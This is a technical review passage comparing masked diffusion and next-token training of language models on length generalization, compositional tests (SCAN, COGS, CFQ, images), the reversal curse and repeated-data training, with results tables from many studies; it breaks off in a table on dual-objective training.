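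### One level deeper than training

Kim and No tested depth with ListOps, a set of nested expressions built from simple operations on digits. One of their examples is

`SUMMOD(MAX(MIN(2, 5), 7), MIN(3, 8))`

where SUMMOD adds its arguments and keeps the last digit. The inner MIN gives 2, so MAX compares 2 with 7 and gives 7. The other MIN gives 3, and SUMMOD turns 7 + 3 = 10 into 0. The model has to write the result of every operation, with inner results before the outer ones that use them, so the correct answer is 2730. Depth is the number of operations on the longest chain of nesting, which is three here (SUMMOD, MAX, MIN).

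The masked diffusion models had 11.9 million parameters and were trained on 200,000 expressions of depths 1 to 5, with fewer examples at greater depths. The table gives the share of answers with every digit right. "Inner first" means the model finished all the innermost operations before moving outwards.

| Depth | Random masking, confidence | Random masking, inner first | PAPL, confidence | PAPL, inner first | PUMA, confidence | PUMA, inner first |
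|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.658 | 0.640 | 0.922 | 0.898 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.830 | 0.782 |
| 6 (untrained) | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.230 | 0.193 | 0.203 | 0.183 |
| 7 (untrained) | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

With random masking, accuracy fell from 99.6 percent at the greatest training depth to 33 percent one level deeper and about 1 percent two levels deeper. On addition, a model trained the same way could handle carry chains far longer than those in its training data.

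Scoring only whole answers makes the fall look steeper than it is for individual digits. If an expression has ten operations and the errors are independent, a model that gets 90 percent of the digits right will get about a third of the answers completely right, and one that gets 65 percent of the digits right will get about 1 percent. The model may therefore still have computed most operations correctly at depth 6.

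Decoding order does not explain the failure. When the model works outwards from the innermost operations, it already has the results it needs for each operation, and if these are correct, it only has to take a minimum or add a few digits. The harder part is probably finding those results. In multi-digit addition, the information needed for a column is always one place to the right. But in ListOps, the network has to match brackets to find an operation's arguments, then find their results among the digits it has already written, and the distances vary between expressions.

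Position may also have contributed. The models learned a separate vector for each position, and deeper expressions tend to be longer, so some test tokens probably occupied positions where the network had little or no training. The answer also occupied a fixed 20 positions, including padding.

These results show that random masking alone is not enough to make a model generalize to deeper expressions. Kim and No trained no next-token model, so the results don't show whether next-token training would do better or worse. A next-token model writing the same digits would always have the inner results in its context when it reached an outer operation, without having to choose a decoding order. It could still have the same trouble matching brackets or using untrained positions.

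### Extending length without denoising

Several groups have extended length generalization a long way without changing the training objective. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) changed the training data instead. They trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, writing the units digit first. Models trained only on this task failed on longer numbers. The researchers then added two related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking the columns that produce a carry. With these tasks in the training data, the best runs could add numbers of up to about 32 digits.

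The extra tasks did more than accustom the network to more positions, since addition did not improve when Cai and colleagues instead trained it to copy the first of two longer numbers in the same format. But marking the carries is the hard part of addition. Each digit of the sum then comes from adding the incoming carry to the carry-free result, so the model had practised nearly everything except that last step at the full length. Longer subtraction problems, a less direct hint, also helped. In either case, someone has to supply correct labels for longer problems of a related kind, so the method suits domains where parts of a hard problem are easy to check.

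The benefit was limited in range and strongest when the related tasks were between half and twice as long as the main one. It also varied between runs that differed only in their initial weights. Ordinary pretraining had a similar effect. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of a 360-million-parameter language model on short additions, and those from later in pretraining handled longer numbers better.

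Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, changed how much computation the network does. A looped Transformer sends its data through the same layers many times:

$$H^{(t)} = \text{Block}\big(H^{(t-1)} + H^{(0)}\big).$$

Here $H^{(0)}$ represents the input, which the network adds back on every pass, and $t$ counts the passes. The network can make more passes on a longer problem without more parameters. Kuo and colleagues trained such models, without position encodings, on problems of length below 20 and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60.

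They compared four ways of choosing the number of passes during training. In the learned version, a small extra network gives a probability to each stopping point. Training samples a stopping point, measures the error there, and makes stopping points with low error more likely. The table shows average accuracy on the longer binary addition and sequence-copying problems. "Best stop" uses the correct answer to pick the best number of passes, while "own stop" uses the rule the model would follow in practice.

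| Passes in training | Addition, best stop (%) | Addition, own stop (%) | Copying, best stop (%) | Copying, own stop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 62.3 | 33.0 |
| Equal to the length | 22.1 | 14.3 | 68.7 | 43.8 |
| Length plus or minus up to 5 | 30.9 | 29.6 | 55.9 | 54.4 |
| Learned | 45.0 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 41.3 |

Learned stopping was best on addition, a bracket language, and listing the distinct symbols in a sequence. On addition, though, its average accuracy stayed above 90 percent only up to 30 digits, even with the best stopping point. On copying, with the best stopping point, it was the worst of the four. Its copying results were very consistent from run to run, so training had reliably found a computation that didn't extend well to longer inputs.

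Looping can be combined with either objective, so an experiment could vary the two separately. In *Looped Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) looped two early layers of a masked diffusion model. The looped model scored up to 8.5 points higher on GSM8K than an unlooped model of the same size, and it also beat deeper models that used similar computation per training step. Its fit to text was still improving at 24 passes, twice the maximum in training. They did not test it on longer problems.

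The largest extensions came from external memory. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained models with the next-token objective on worked additions of numbers with up to five digits. The models could create a pointer into the text, move it one token left or right, and read the token there. Mamba and an LSTM then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Transformers with the same training failed on longer numbers, as did models that lacked the tool or the written steps, or could use the tool only once.

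Malach and colleagues also proved that models with fixed-size memory, like these two, must use a tool repeatedly to produce sufficiently long answers. A thousand-digit answer has about $10^{1000}$ possible values, which take 3,322 bits to tell apart. A model with fewer bits of memory can't produce them all, however long it reasons. Real networks usually have more memory than that, so this argument doesn't explain why models without the tool fail at much shorter lengths.

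*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports an even larger extension with small trainable controllers. They learned from expert demonstrations on numbers of at most three digits, and the controllers from several runs could then add 5,000-digit numbers. Some training schedules failed, and more training did not always help. The paper also constructs controllers that reproduce the same demonstrations but follow a wrong rule, so matching the demonstrations is not enough to identify the correct one.

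In both experiments, the training data spelled out the procedure step by step, and the models had to learn to carry it out. At each step, the model reads two digits, adds the carry, writes a digit and moves on, whether the number has five digits or a thousand. This leaves much less for the network to extrapolate than when it has to infer the procedure from sums and answers. People can use such training when they can't check long results by hand, but only if they can write down a correct method.

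### Finding facts in long texts

Large language models allow a different length test, because each is trained on texts up to a maximum length. In *LongLLaDA*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared LLaDA, trained on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, with LLaMA3, trained on up to about 8,000. They hid a fact in a long text and asked each model to retrieve it. Both models were perfect within their training length. In texts longer than 8,000 tokens, LLaMA3 could not find the fact at any position. LLaDA could still find it in texts of up to 24,000 tokens if it was within about the last 4,000.

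Liu and colleagues trace this to the distances between tokens in each model's training. Both models use rotary position encodings, which rotate parts of each token's vector by an angle that depends on its position, so that attention depends on the distance between two tokens. LLaMA3 attends only backwards, so its training covered distances from 0 to 8,191. LLaDA attends in both directions, so its training covered distances from −4,095 to 4,095. For some of the slower rotations, LLaDA's range covers a complete cycle, while LLaMA3's covers only part of one. A longer text therefore produces fewer values that are unfamiliar to LLaDA. But LLaDA's training never required it to use a token more than 4,095 places away, which fits its failure to find more distant facts.

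If this explanation is right, the advantage comes from two-way attention, and a model with that kind of attention and a different objective might share it. Diffusion training also doesn't always make a model stable on long texts. *DiffuMamba* (2025) compares diffusion language models that were all trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the Transformer's perplexity on one dataset rose from 36.6 to 63.8, while the perplexity of two Mamba-based models stayed flat or improved. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports that continuous diffusion models also tend to repeat themselves and drift off topic when they generate text beyond their training length.

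Finding a fact in a long text also differs from applying a rule to a longer problem. To find a fact, the model locates one passage and copies from it, which takes about as many steps in a text of 16,000 tokens as in one of 4,000. In a longer sum, each extra digit adds a step that depends on the one before. The closest task to this in Liu and colleagues' tests is aggregation, where the model follows a chain of variable assignments or finds the most common words. The table gives the base models' scores with and without stretching the position encodings at test time, which needs no training.

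| Model | Retrieval, 4,000 tokens | Aggregation, 4,000 tokens | Retrieval, 16,000 tokens | Aggregation, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 99.7 | 65.2 | 22.0 | 1.9 |
| LLaDA, stretched | 100.0 | 83.8 | 97.2 | 51.8 |
| LLaMA3 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3, stretched | 99.9 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 86.6 |

Without the adjustment, LLaDA has an advantage in retrieval at 16,000 tokens but almost none in aggregation. With the adjustment, the two models do equally well at retrieval, and LLaMA3 is far ahead in aggregation. But LLaDA did better at answering questions about 4,000-token texts, scoring 82.5 to LLaMA3's 67.5. The models also differ in training data and attention, so these results don't show that the objective caused any of the gaps.

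### No matched comparison on longer arithmetic

No published experiment appears to have trained next-token and masked diffusion models on short arithmetic problems and compared them on longer ones, with the data, model size and training budget held fixed. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* is a controlled comparison, but it covers learning speed, training time and the variety of the generated text. Jeong and Park's sums all had six digits. IRED was tested on larger graphs, but without a next-token baseline.

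Yang and colleagues provide the closest comparison, though their task was parity. Their diffusion model, which could delete tokens, had only about 200 parameters and worked at every length they tested. A much larger next-token model, trained on far more data, failed beyond its training lengths. But the models differed in their available operations and training examples as well as their objectives.

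A fair test on addition would need the same digit order for both models and a position encoding that works with both types of attention, and it should not give either model the length of the answer. It would also need many runs. Kuo and colleagues trained 32 looped models on addition for each of their methods. When the number of passes equalled the length of the input, average accuracy on longer sums was 22.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points between runs, so comparing one run of each objective could easily favor the worse one.

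## New combinations and reversed relations

SCAN, a dataset that Lake and Baroni released in 2018, tests new combinations of familiar parts with short commands that a model has to translate into actions. For example, `turn left twice and jump` becomes `LTURN LTURN JUMP`. In the best-known version of the test, the training commands include `jump` by itself, but only other verbs appear in longer commands such as `walk twice after turn left`. The model then has to translate commands like this one:

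`jump twice after turn left` → `LTURN JUMP JUMP`

"X twice after Y" means doing Y once and then X two times. The model was trained on that pattern and on the word `jump`, so it only has to put `JUMP` in place of `WALK`. Researchers call this way of dividing the training and test problems a compositional split.

Other SCAN splits hold out a whole phrase pattern, such as "around right", or keep the longest commands for the test. CFQ, a larger dataset of English questions to translate into database queries, comes with an automatic splitting method called maximum compound divergence (MCD). MCD makes the combinations of rules as different as possible between training and test while keeping the frequency of each rule about the same.

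### Masked pretraining on SCAN, CFQ and COGS

Early results on these datasets seemed to favour masked training. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned T5, a family of Google models pretrained to restore hidden stretches of text. They compared it with an identical small model without pretraining and with CGPS, an architecture designed for SCAN that processes word meaning and sentence structure separately. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model got right.

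| Test | Small T5, no pretraining | Small T5, pretrained | Largest T5, pretrained | CGPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of `jump` | 1.4 | 84.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| SCAN, new pattern "around right" | 5.3 | 31.8 | 49.2 | 83.2 |
| SCAN, longer commands | 19.4 | 10.9 | 2.0 | 20.3 |
| SCAN, MCD | 0.9 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| CFQ, MCD | 21.4 | 28.0 | 40.9 | 7.1 |

Pretraining nearly solved the `jump` test and roughly doubled the previous best CFQ score of 18.9 percent. CGPS did as well on `jump` but worse than an ordinary Transformer on CFQ. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives similar words similar internal representations, which makes it easier to substitute one verb for another. That would explain why pretraining helped most with `jump` and didn't help with longer commands.

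Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, varied what the models were pretrained on. Orhan used SCAN and COGS, a dataset of more natural English sentences that a model translates into logical formulas. The scores are averages over seven SCAN splits and over the COGS generalization test:

| Model | Pretraining data | SCAN (%) | COGS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
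| T5, 220 million parameters | none | 43.3 | 32.3 |
| T5 | mostly English text | 65.2 | 83.3 |
| Multilingual T5 | 101 languages, under 5% English | 56.1 | 83.4 |
| CodeT5 | mostly program code | 66.4 | 82.6 |
| Protein T5 | protein sequences | 32.5 | 16.1 |
| Translation model, 74 million parameters | none | 59.4 | 62.7 |
| Translation model | German to French | 70.6 | 83.4 |

A model pretrained only on German and French did as well on COGS as one pretrained mostly on English, which counts against the idea that pretraining helps mainly by grouping similar English words. Orhan also found that pretraining did not harm length generalization at this model size. It raised T5's score on longer SCAN commands from 7.5 to 13.5 percent.

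Both experiments compare pretraining with no pretraining, so neither shows that masked training beats next-token training. The translation model gained 21 points on COGS even though it learned to write French one token at a time, without any masking. T5 also writes its answers from left to right and was fine-tuned with next-token prediction.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that specialized architectures and methods that add recombined training examples score close to perfect on SCAN and COGS. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that plain Transformers trained only on SCAN still fail on longer commands and new patterns.

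### Five objectives and one grammar rule

No study seems to have compared next-token and masked diffusion training on SCAN, COGS or CFQ, even in 2025 and 2026. The closest experiment on text is in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), which trained small Transformers from scratch with five objectives. One task was to turn a statement such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" into a question. The correct answer, "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front. A model that always moves the first auxiliary would produce "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

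In the training questions, both rules gave the same result. Sentences with a clause after the subject, like the one about the walrus, appeared only in a copying task. The test therefore combined a familiar kind of sentence with a familiar task. But as with rule-breaking prompts, the training data did not determine which rule was right.

Nearly all the models were close to perfect on ordinary test sentences. On the new combinations, only next-token training over the whole text did well on all five tasks. It averaged about 75 percent on English questions, and some runs reached 100 percent. The masked objective, which hid the places in the question where an auxiliary could go, failed to generalize on this task at every model size tested.

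This is evidence against a general advantage for masking, but the masked models were trained to fill in only a few positions, always chosen in the same way. Ahuja and colleagues first tried random masking, but it did poorly even on ordinary sentences. They did not try masked diffusion.

How much of the text the model learns to predict may matter more than the direction of prediction. Next-token prediction with a loss only on the question, another of the five objectives, averaged at most 60 percent on the English task, and only with a deeper network. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that phrase structure makes whole sentences simpler to describe, even if "move the first auxiliary" is the simpler rule for a single word. Masked diffusion over the whole text also predicts every token, so it might get the same benefit.

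Masked training can produce models that follow phrase structure. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) found this preference in models pretrained solely to restore masked text, and proposed training identical models with different objectives to test whether masking was the reason.

A small change to the data led networks to the correct rule more reliably than any choice of objective. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the correct rule to the original 100,000, and the next-token model then generalized perfectly. Without these examples, the networks seemed to contain both the correct rule and the incorrect one. Removing some attention heads from one partly trained network raised its accuracy from 30 percent to 100 percent, while removing others lowered it to zero.

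### Discrete and continuous objectives for images

Researchers have varied the objective more systematically for images. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained models to draw a shape from a description of its form, colour and size. Each attribute had two values, giving eight combinations. The models trained on four of these: a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one attribute. The hardest test was a small blue triangle, which differs from every training shape in at least two attributes.

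The comparison starts with MaskGIT, which works much like masked diffusion for text. It divides an image into patches, represents each patch by a token from a fixed list, and learns to recover hidden tokens. At the other end is DiT, a diffusion model that removes Gaussian noise from continuous values. Farid and colleagues moved from one to the other in steps:

- They gave DiT both a discrete and a continuous image encoder. It ended up generalizing about equally well with either.
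- They kept MaskGIT's masking but had the model predict continuous values instead of tokens. This caused a large jump in accuracy on new combinations.
- They kept the masking and the continuous values but switched to a diffusion loss. This helped further, though by less.

They also trained two models that generate the image patch by patch in a fixed order, as a next-token model does. A separate classifier checked whether each image had all three requested attributes:

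| Training | Predicts | Training combinations (%) | One attribute away (%) | Two attributes away (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked (MaskGIT) | tokens | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| Next-token | tokens | 86.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| Next-patch | continuous values | 90.2 | 64.1 | 46.9 |
| Diffusion (DiT) | continuous values | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |

Over all four new combinations, DiT averaged 98.4 percent, MaskGIT 39.5 percent, and the next-token model with discrete tokens about 30 percent. Masking was somewhat better than next-token training overall but worse on the hardest combination, where both did worse than choosing the attributes at random (12.5 percent). Switching from discrete tokens to continuous values made a much larger difference than switching from next-token training to masking.

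MaskGIT still failed on the hardest combination when Farid and colleagues changed its depth, learning rate and training length. Confidence decoding didn't cause the failure either, since filling in the patches in random order instead lowered the average on new combinations to 28.8 percent.

Masked diffusion language models resemble MaskGIT, the model that failed, because they also predict discrete tokens. If the result carries over to text, it would favour continuous diffusion over masking. It may not carry over, because colours and sizes vary smoothly, so a small error in a continuous value usually produces a similar image, while there is no comparable scale between `JUMP` and `WALK`. Farid and colleagues can only speculate about why continuous objectives help.

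The paper's only language experiment tested a Llama model on a card game that required combining two rules it had practised separately. The model solved 12.3 percent of the problems when it reasoned in continuous vectors and 4.9 percent when it reasoned in words. The experiment varied how the model reasons at intermediate steps, so it doesn't compare masked and next-token training.

Training data also had a large effect on results with images. When Farid and colleagues described the shapes in words instead of giving exact attribute values, DiT's average on new combinations fell from 98.4 to 65.6 percent. Leaving some attributes out of the training descriptions lowered it to 47.3 percent. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that, for a fixed number of training images, a wider variety of combinations helps more than extra examples of the same ones. Jeong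 and Park's resampled addition data had a similar benefit.

### Why next-token models fail on reversed facts

Masked training has a clearer advantage when a question reverses a fact from the training text. A next-token model that has learned "Paris is the capital of France" may complete that sentence but fail to answer "What is the capital of France?" Researchers call this the reversal curse.

To see where it comes from, shorten the fact to two tokens, $x_1$ for Paris and $x_2$ for France. The next-token loss is

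$$-\log p(x_1) - \log p(x_2 \mid x_1).$$

Training improves the prediction of France from Paris, but the question asks for $p(x_1 \mid x_2)$, which the loss doesn't contain. In theory, this probability follows from the other two:

$$p(x_1 \mid x_2) = \frac{p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,p(x_2 \mid x')}.$$

To use this formula, a model would have to check how strongly each possible city $x'$ predicts France. A network that reads "France" and predicts the next token does not make these checks.

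In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) compared training objectives on made-up pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long. They trained models on all the pairs and some of the questions about them, then tested the models on the remaining questions.

| Training | Value from key (%) | Key from value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100 | 0 |
| Next-token, plus every sequence backwards | 100 | 0 |
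| Masked, fixed rate | 21 | 22 |
| Masked, varying rate | 100 | 100 |

Training with a varying masking rate is essentially masked diffusion. The models in the table have different architectures, but Kitouni and colleagues found consistent results when they used the same architecture for every objective.

Reading the text backwards doesn't help because it also reverses the tokens within each name. If the pair is `a b : c d`, the backwards version is `d c : b a`, but the question contains `c d` and the correct answer is `a b`. Reversing the order of the names while keeping each one intact works, but someone has to mark where each name begins and ends. Masking at a fixed low rate fails because it rarely hides a whole name. The model can often guess the missing part from the rest of the name, so it gets little practice at recovering the name from the other side of the pair.

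On a harder task with 10,000 fictional biographies, the model with the varying masking rate could find a name from a birth date 68 percent of the time, while next-token models never could. Its accuracy kept improving long after it could perfectly find the date from the name, so stopping the experiment at that point would have understated the benefit of masking.

### Shared storage and attention

Random masking alone does not fully explain the advantage. When a masked model trains on "A is B", it sometimes has to fill the blank in "_ is B". The reversed question is "B is _", which puts B before the blank instead of after it. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) ask why learning to fill the first blank should help a model fill the second.

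They analysed a Transformer with a single attention layer. When it fills a blank at position $i$, a visible token B at position $j$ adds the following amount to the score for the answer A:

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}.$$

$Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B supports A as the answer, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention from the blank to B. $Y_{A,B}$ is the same wherever B appears if the position encodings affect only attention, as rotary encodings do. Suppose $Y_{A,B}$ is 5, and the attention is 0.8 in the trained order and 0.4 in the reversed order. B then adds 4 to the score for A in the trained order and still adds 2 in the reversed order.

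Training on "_ is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, which the reversed question also uses. Next-token training on "A is B" instead raises $Y_{B,A}$, the support that A gives to B. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) had already established this asymmetry for a simplified next-token model. In its experiments, the reversal curse remained when the models used relative position encodings or no position encodings.

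Jeon and colleagues tested their explanation with sequences such as `d0D`, in which a lowercase letter always comes before its capital and zeros fill the other positions. The models then had to recover the lowercase letter when it came after the capital. Changing only the position encoding had a dramatic effect:

| Model | Trained order, length 10 (%) | Reversed, length 10 (%) | Reversed, length 20 (%) |
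|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, learned absolute positions | 98.3 | 11.5 | 27.8 |
| Masked diffusion, rotary encoding | 99.3 | 43.1 | 55.7 |
| Masked diffusion, ALiBi | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Next-token | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Learned absolute positions alter the information each token supplies, so what the model learns about `D` in one place doesn't fully apply in another. ALiBi only adds a distance-based bias to each attention score. Rotary encodings also change the match between the blank and the visible token, which may explain why they transfer less well.

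The next-token baseline is modelled on GPT-2, which uses learned absolute positions. If the baseline does too, the fairest comparison is with the masked model that scored 11.5 percent, not the one that scored 99.8 percent. The objective still matters, but a large part of masked diffusion's apparent advantage could come from the position encoding.

The proofs cover only the one-layer model, and the result for rotary encodings needs a statistical assumption that may not hold in practice. Jeon and colleagues did find similar behaviour in LLaDA. As they fine-tuned it on facts in one order, the probability it assigned to the right answer for reversed questions rose steadily but stayed below the probability for the trained order.

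A model can also avoid the reversal curse without masking. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the curse to inconsistent and entangled internal representations of the same concept. They address this by training a model to predict internal representations instead of tokens. Farid and colleagues added a similar objective to MaskGIT, which also made it better at drawing new combinations.

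### Recalling a fact or applying a rule

Most of these reversal tests measure access to a stored fact. The keys and values in Kitouni and colleagues' experiment were arbitrary, so a model that had not stored the right key could not derive it from a rule. The reversed question also takes no more steps than the original. Jeon and colleagues note that strong next-token models can often work out a reversed relation when the prompt states the fact. These models can evidently apply the rule, so their difficulty must be in retrieving the fact from their weights.

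Some reversed questions do require a rule. To infer "B's child is A" from "A's parent is B", a model must have learned how "parent" and "child" are related, and it must not treat every relation as working both ways. For example, Alice liking Bob doesn't mean that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues tested for this mistake with chains of three names, and the model trained with a varying masking rate never made it.

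Masked diffusion does much less well when the wording changes. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then fine-tuned it to answer "A's parent is whom?" It scored as follows on four versions of the question:

| Question | Answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0 |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5 |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9 |
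| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7 |

LLaDA did worse on "Whose child is A?" than on "Who is B's child?", even though the first question goes from A to B, like the training statements. Direction therefore can't be the main problem here. He and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned how the two relations correspond. Their remedy, which includes hiding whole names at once, raised the last score only to 49.8 percent.

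The fine-tuning may have caused much of this failure. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on "A is whose child?" instead, it scored only 6.2 percent on "Who is A's parent?", although that question closely matches the original statements. The model seems to have learned to respond to one wording. Fine-tuning that masks only the answer also gives the model no practice at recovering A from B.

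A reversed fact is therefore a poor substitute for a harder problem. Finding the 4 in `3 + _ = 7` also requires working backwards, but a model that has learned the rule for addition can do this with numbers it has never seen together, whereas no such rule gives the name of Bob's parent. To test whether a model has learned that "parent" and "child" are inverse relations, an experimenter could train it on "A's parent is B" for every pair and "B's child is A" for half of them, then ask for the children in the other half. Comparing the objectives with and without each fact in the prompt would show whether masking improves the model's use of the rule or only its memory of the facts.

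## Language models trained at larger scale on text and code

In experiments with invented names, puzzles or sums, researchers know exactly what a model has and hasn't been trained on. Web text and program code contain problems at many levels of difficulty, so it is much harder to tell which test problems go beyond the training data. Experiments on such data can still show which objective helps a model learn more from a given amount of it.

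*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022), by Wang, Roberts and colleagues in the open research collaboration BigScience, compared the two objectives in models with about 5 billion parameters. On unfamiliar tasks, models trained to predict the next token did best before any fine-tuning, but models that had first learned to restore masked text did best after fine-tuning on a mixture of many tasks. The masked-text models were trained with a small, fixed share of the text hidden, so the study didn't cover masked diffusion.

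### Repeating a limited supply of text

Masked diffusion does best when a model makes many passes over a small amount of text. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models, with between 7 million and 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text. They found that the diffusion models kept improving for ten times as many passes as the next-token models. After a single pass over 100 million tokens, at the model size that standard scaling rules recommend, next-token training had a much lower loss than masked diffusion (7.07 compared with 10.65). With the best model size and number of passes for each objective, masked diffusion had the lower loss (3.55 compared with 3.71).

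To measure how quickly repetition loses its value, they fitted a formula from earlier work on next-token models:

$$D' = U + U R\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R}\right).$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $E$ is the number of passes over them, and $D'$ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The constant $R$ was about 31 for next-token training and about 500 for masked diffusion. A hundred passes over one text are therefore as useful as about 31 times its length in fresh text under next-token training, and about 91 times under masked diffusion.

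The compute masked diffusion needs to catch up with next-token training grows in proportion to $U^{2.174}$, where $U$ is the amount of text, so doubling the text multiplies that compute by about 4.5. For the 15 trillion tokens behind LLaMA3 8B, the full formula gives roughly ten million times the compute used to train that model. The formula is based on experiments with at most 100 million tokens, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that the compute used to train a model with plenty of fresh text is far below the crossover.

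Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover with larger models and more text. They judged the models mainly by benchmark accuracy, and the crossover came sooner than the formula predicts. With a billion parameters and a billion unique tokens, masked diffusion overtook next-token training within 96 passes, which takes less than a tenth of the predicted compute. They also varied the conditions:

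- More unique text delays the crossover. With 96 billion training tokens in total, it appeared when up to about 1.5 billion of them were unique, but not with larger amounts.
- Higher-quality text delays it slightly, because next-token models benefit more from the improvement.
- Larger models bring it forward. Next-token models got worse as they grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters on a billion unique tokens, while diffusion models improved.

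After 480 passes over a billion tokens, the diffusion model scored 56 percent on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. The next-token model scored 41 percent. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the diffusion model scored 33 percent and the next-token model scored 29 percent. Random guessing gives 25 percent on both tests.

The crossover also occurs with code. Ni, Liu and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens, nearly all of them Python. Masked diffusion pulled ahead early in training on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, but only near the end on HumanEval.

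*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the small controlled comparison from 2026, shows the start of this pattern on 50 million tokens of children's stories. The next-token model's loss was lowest after about four and a half passes through the data and then began to rise. The diffusion model's loss was still falling when training ended after six and a half passes. This is weaker evidence than the larger experiments provide, because it comes from one run of each objective and the diffusion model had 32 percent more parameters.

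The crossover is relevant to people who can label only easy problems, because they may have few labels and need to train on them many times. They would also need a lot of compute. Ni, Liu and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need more than 100 times as much training compute as next-token models to reach their best performance.

### Explanations for the crossover

Ni, Liu and colleagues propose three causes for masked diffusion's advantage over next-token training. Masked diffusion learns to predict tokens in any order, it uses more computation on each piece of text, and its random masks turn one text into many different training examples. The third is the easiest to add to next-token training, so they tested it by masking some of the input tokens while the model still predicted the next one. Masking 10 percent of the tokens improved accuracy, but masking most of them ruined it. Even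 with the best setting, accuracy stayed well below that of masked diffusion. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal units during training, also narrowed the gap without closing it.

Prabhudesai and colleagues got no improvement from adding noise to next-token training, whether they hid input tokens or dropped attention weights. Training on the same text in several orders did help. With 16 orders, the next-token loss after 100 passes came close to that of masked diffusion. This supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the third, because each new order also gives the model a new set of exercises.

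Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran similar controls in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* and found that next-token training could outperform denoising. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. The table gives the models' average accuracy on six benchmarks. Weight decay, a standard technique, pulls a network's parameters towards zero, and its usual strength is 0.1.

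| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-token | 46.83 |
| Next-token, with a random share of the input masked | 47.98 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.08 |
| Next-token, weight decay of 0.5 | 49.95 |
| Next-token, 10 percent dropout in the MLP layers | 51.30 |

Next-token training matched masked diffusion when the input was masked, and beat it by more than three points with ordinary dropout. Predicting tokens in any order added almost nothing in this experiment.

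The type of dropout probably explains some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues tried dropping attention weights, as Prabhudesai and colleagues did, but this barely improved benchmark scores. Gao and colleagues also had five unique tokens per parameter, while Ni, Liu and colleagues had one, and both more text and smaller models delay the crossover. The comparison may also have been unfair to masked diffusion, because Gao and colleagues report no diffusion model with the extra dropout or weight decay, and 120 passes may have been too few for diffusion.

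Still, the crossover may be partly due to a next-token baseline with too little protection against overfitting, rather than to the objective. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, which Gao and colleagues found doesn't stop a next-token model from overfitting.

### Training on both objectives

A model doesn't have to use only one objective. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, minimized a weighted sum of the two losses,

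$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MD}},$$

with a single Transformer that switches between causal and full attention. They trained 50 models with 470 million parameters, each on 32 billion tokens in total, and varied both $\alpha$ and the number of passes. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks when the models worked from left to right, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score is 100.

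| Passes over the text | Best $\alpha$ | Score with both objectives | Score with next-token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63/64 | 26.9 | 26.1 |
| 32 | 3/4 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| 128 | 1/8 | 19.1 | 9.4 |

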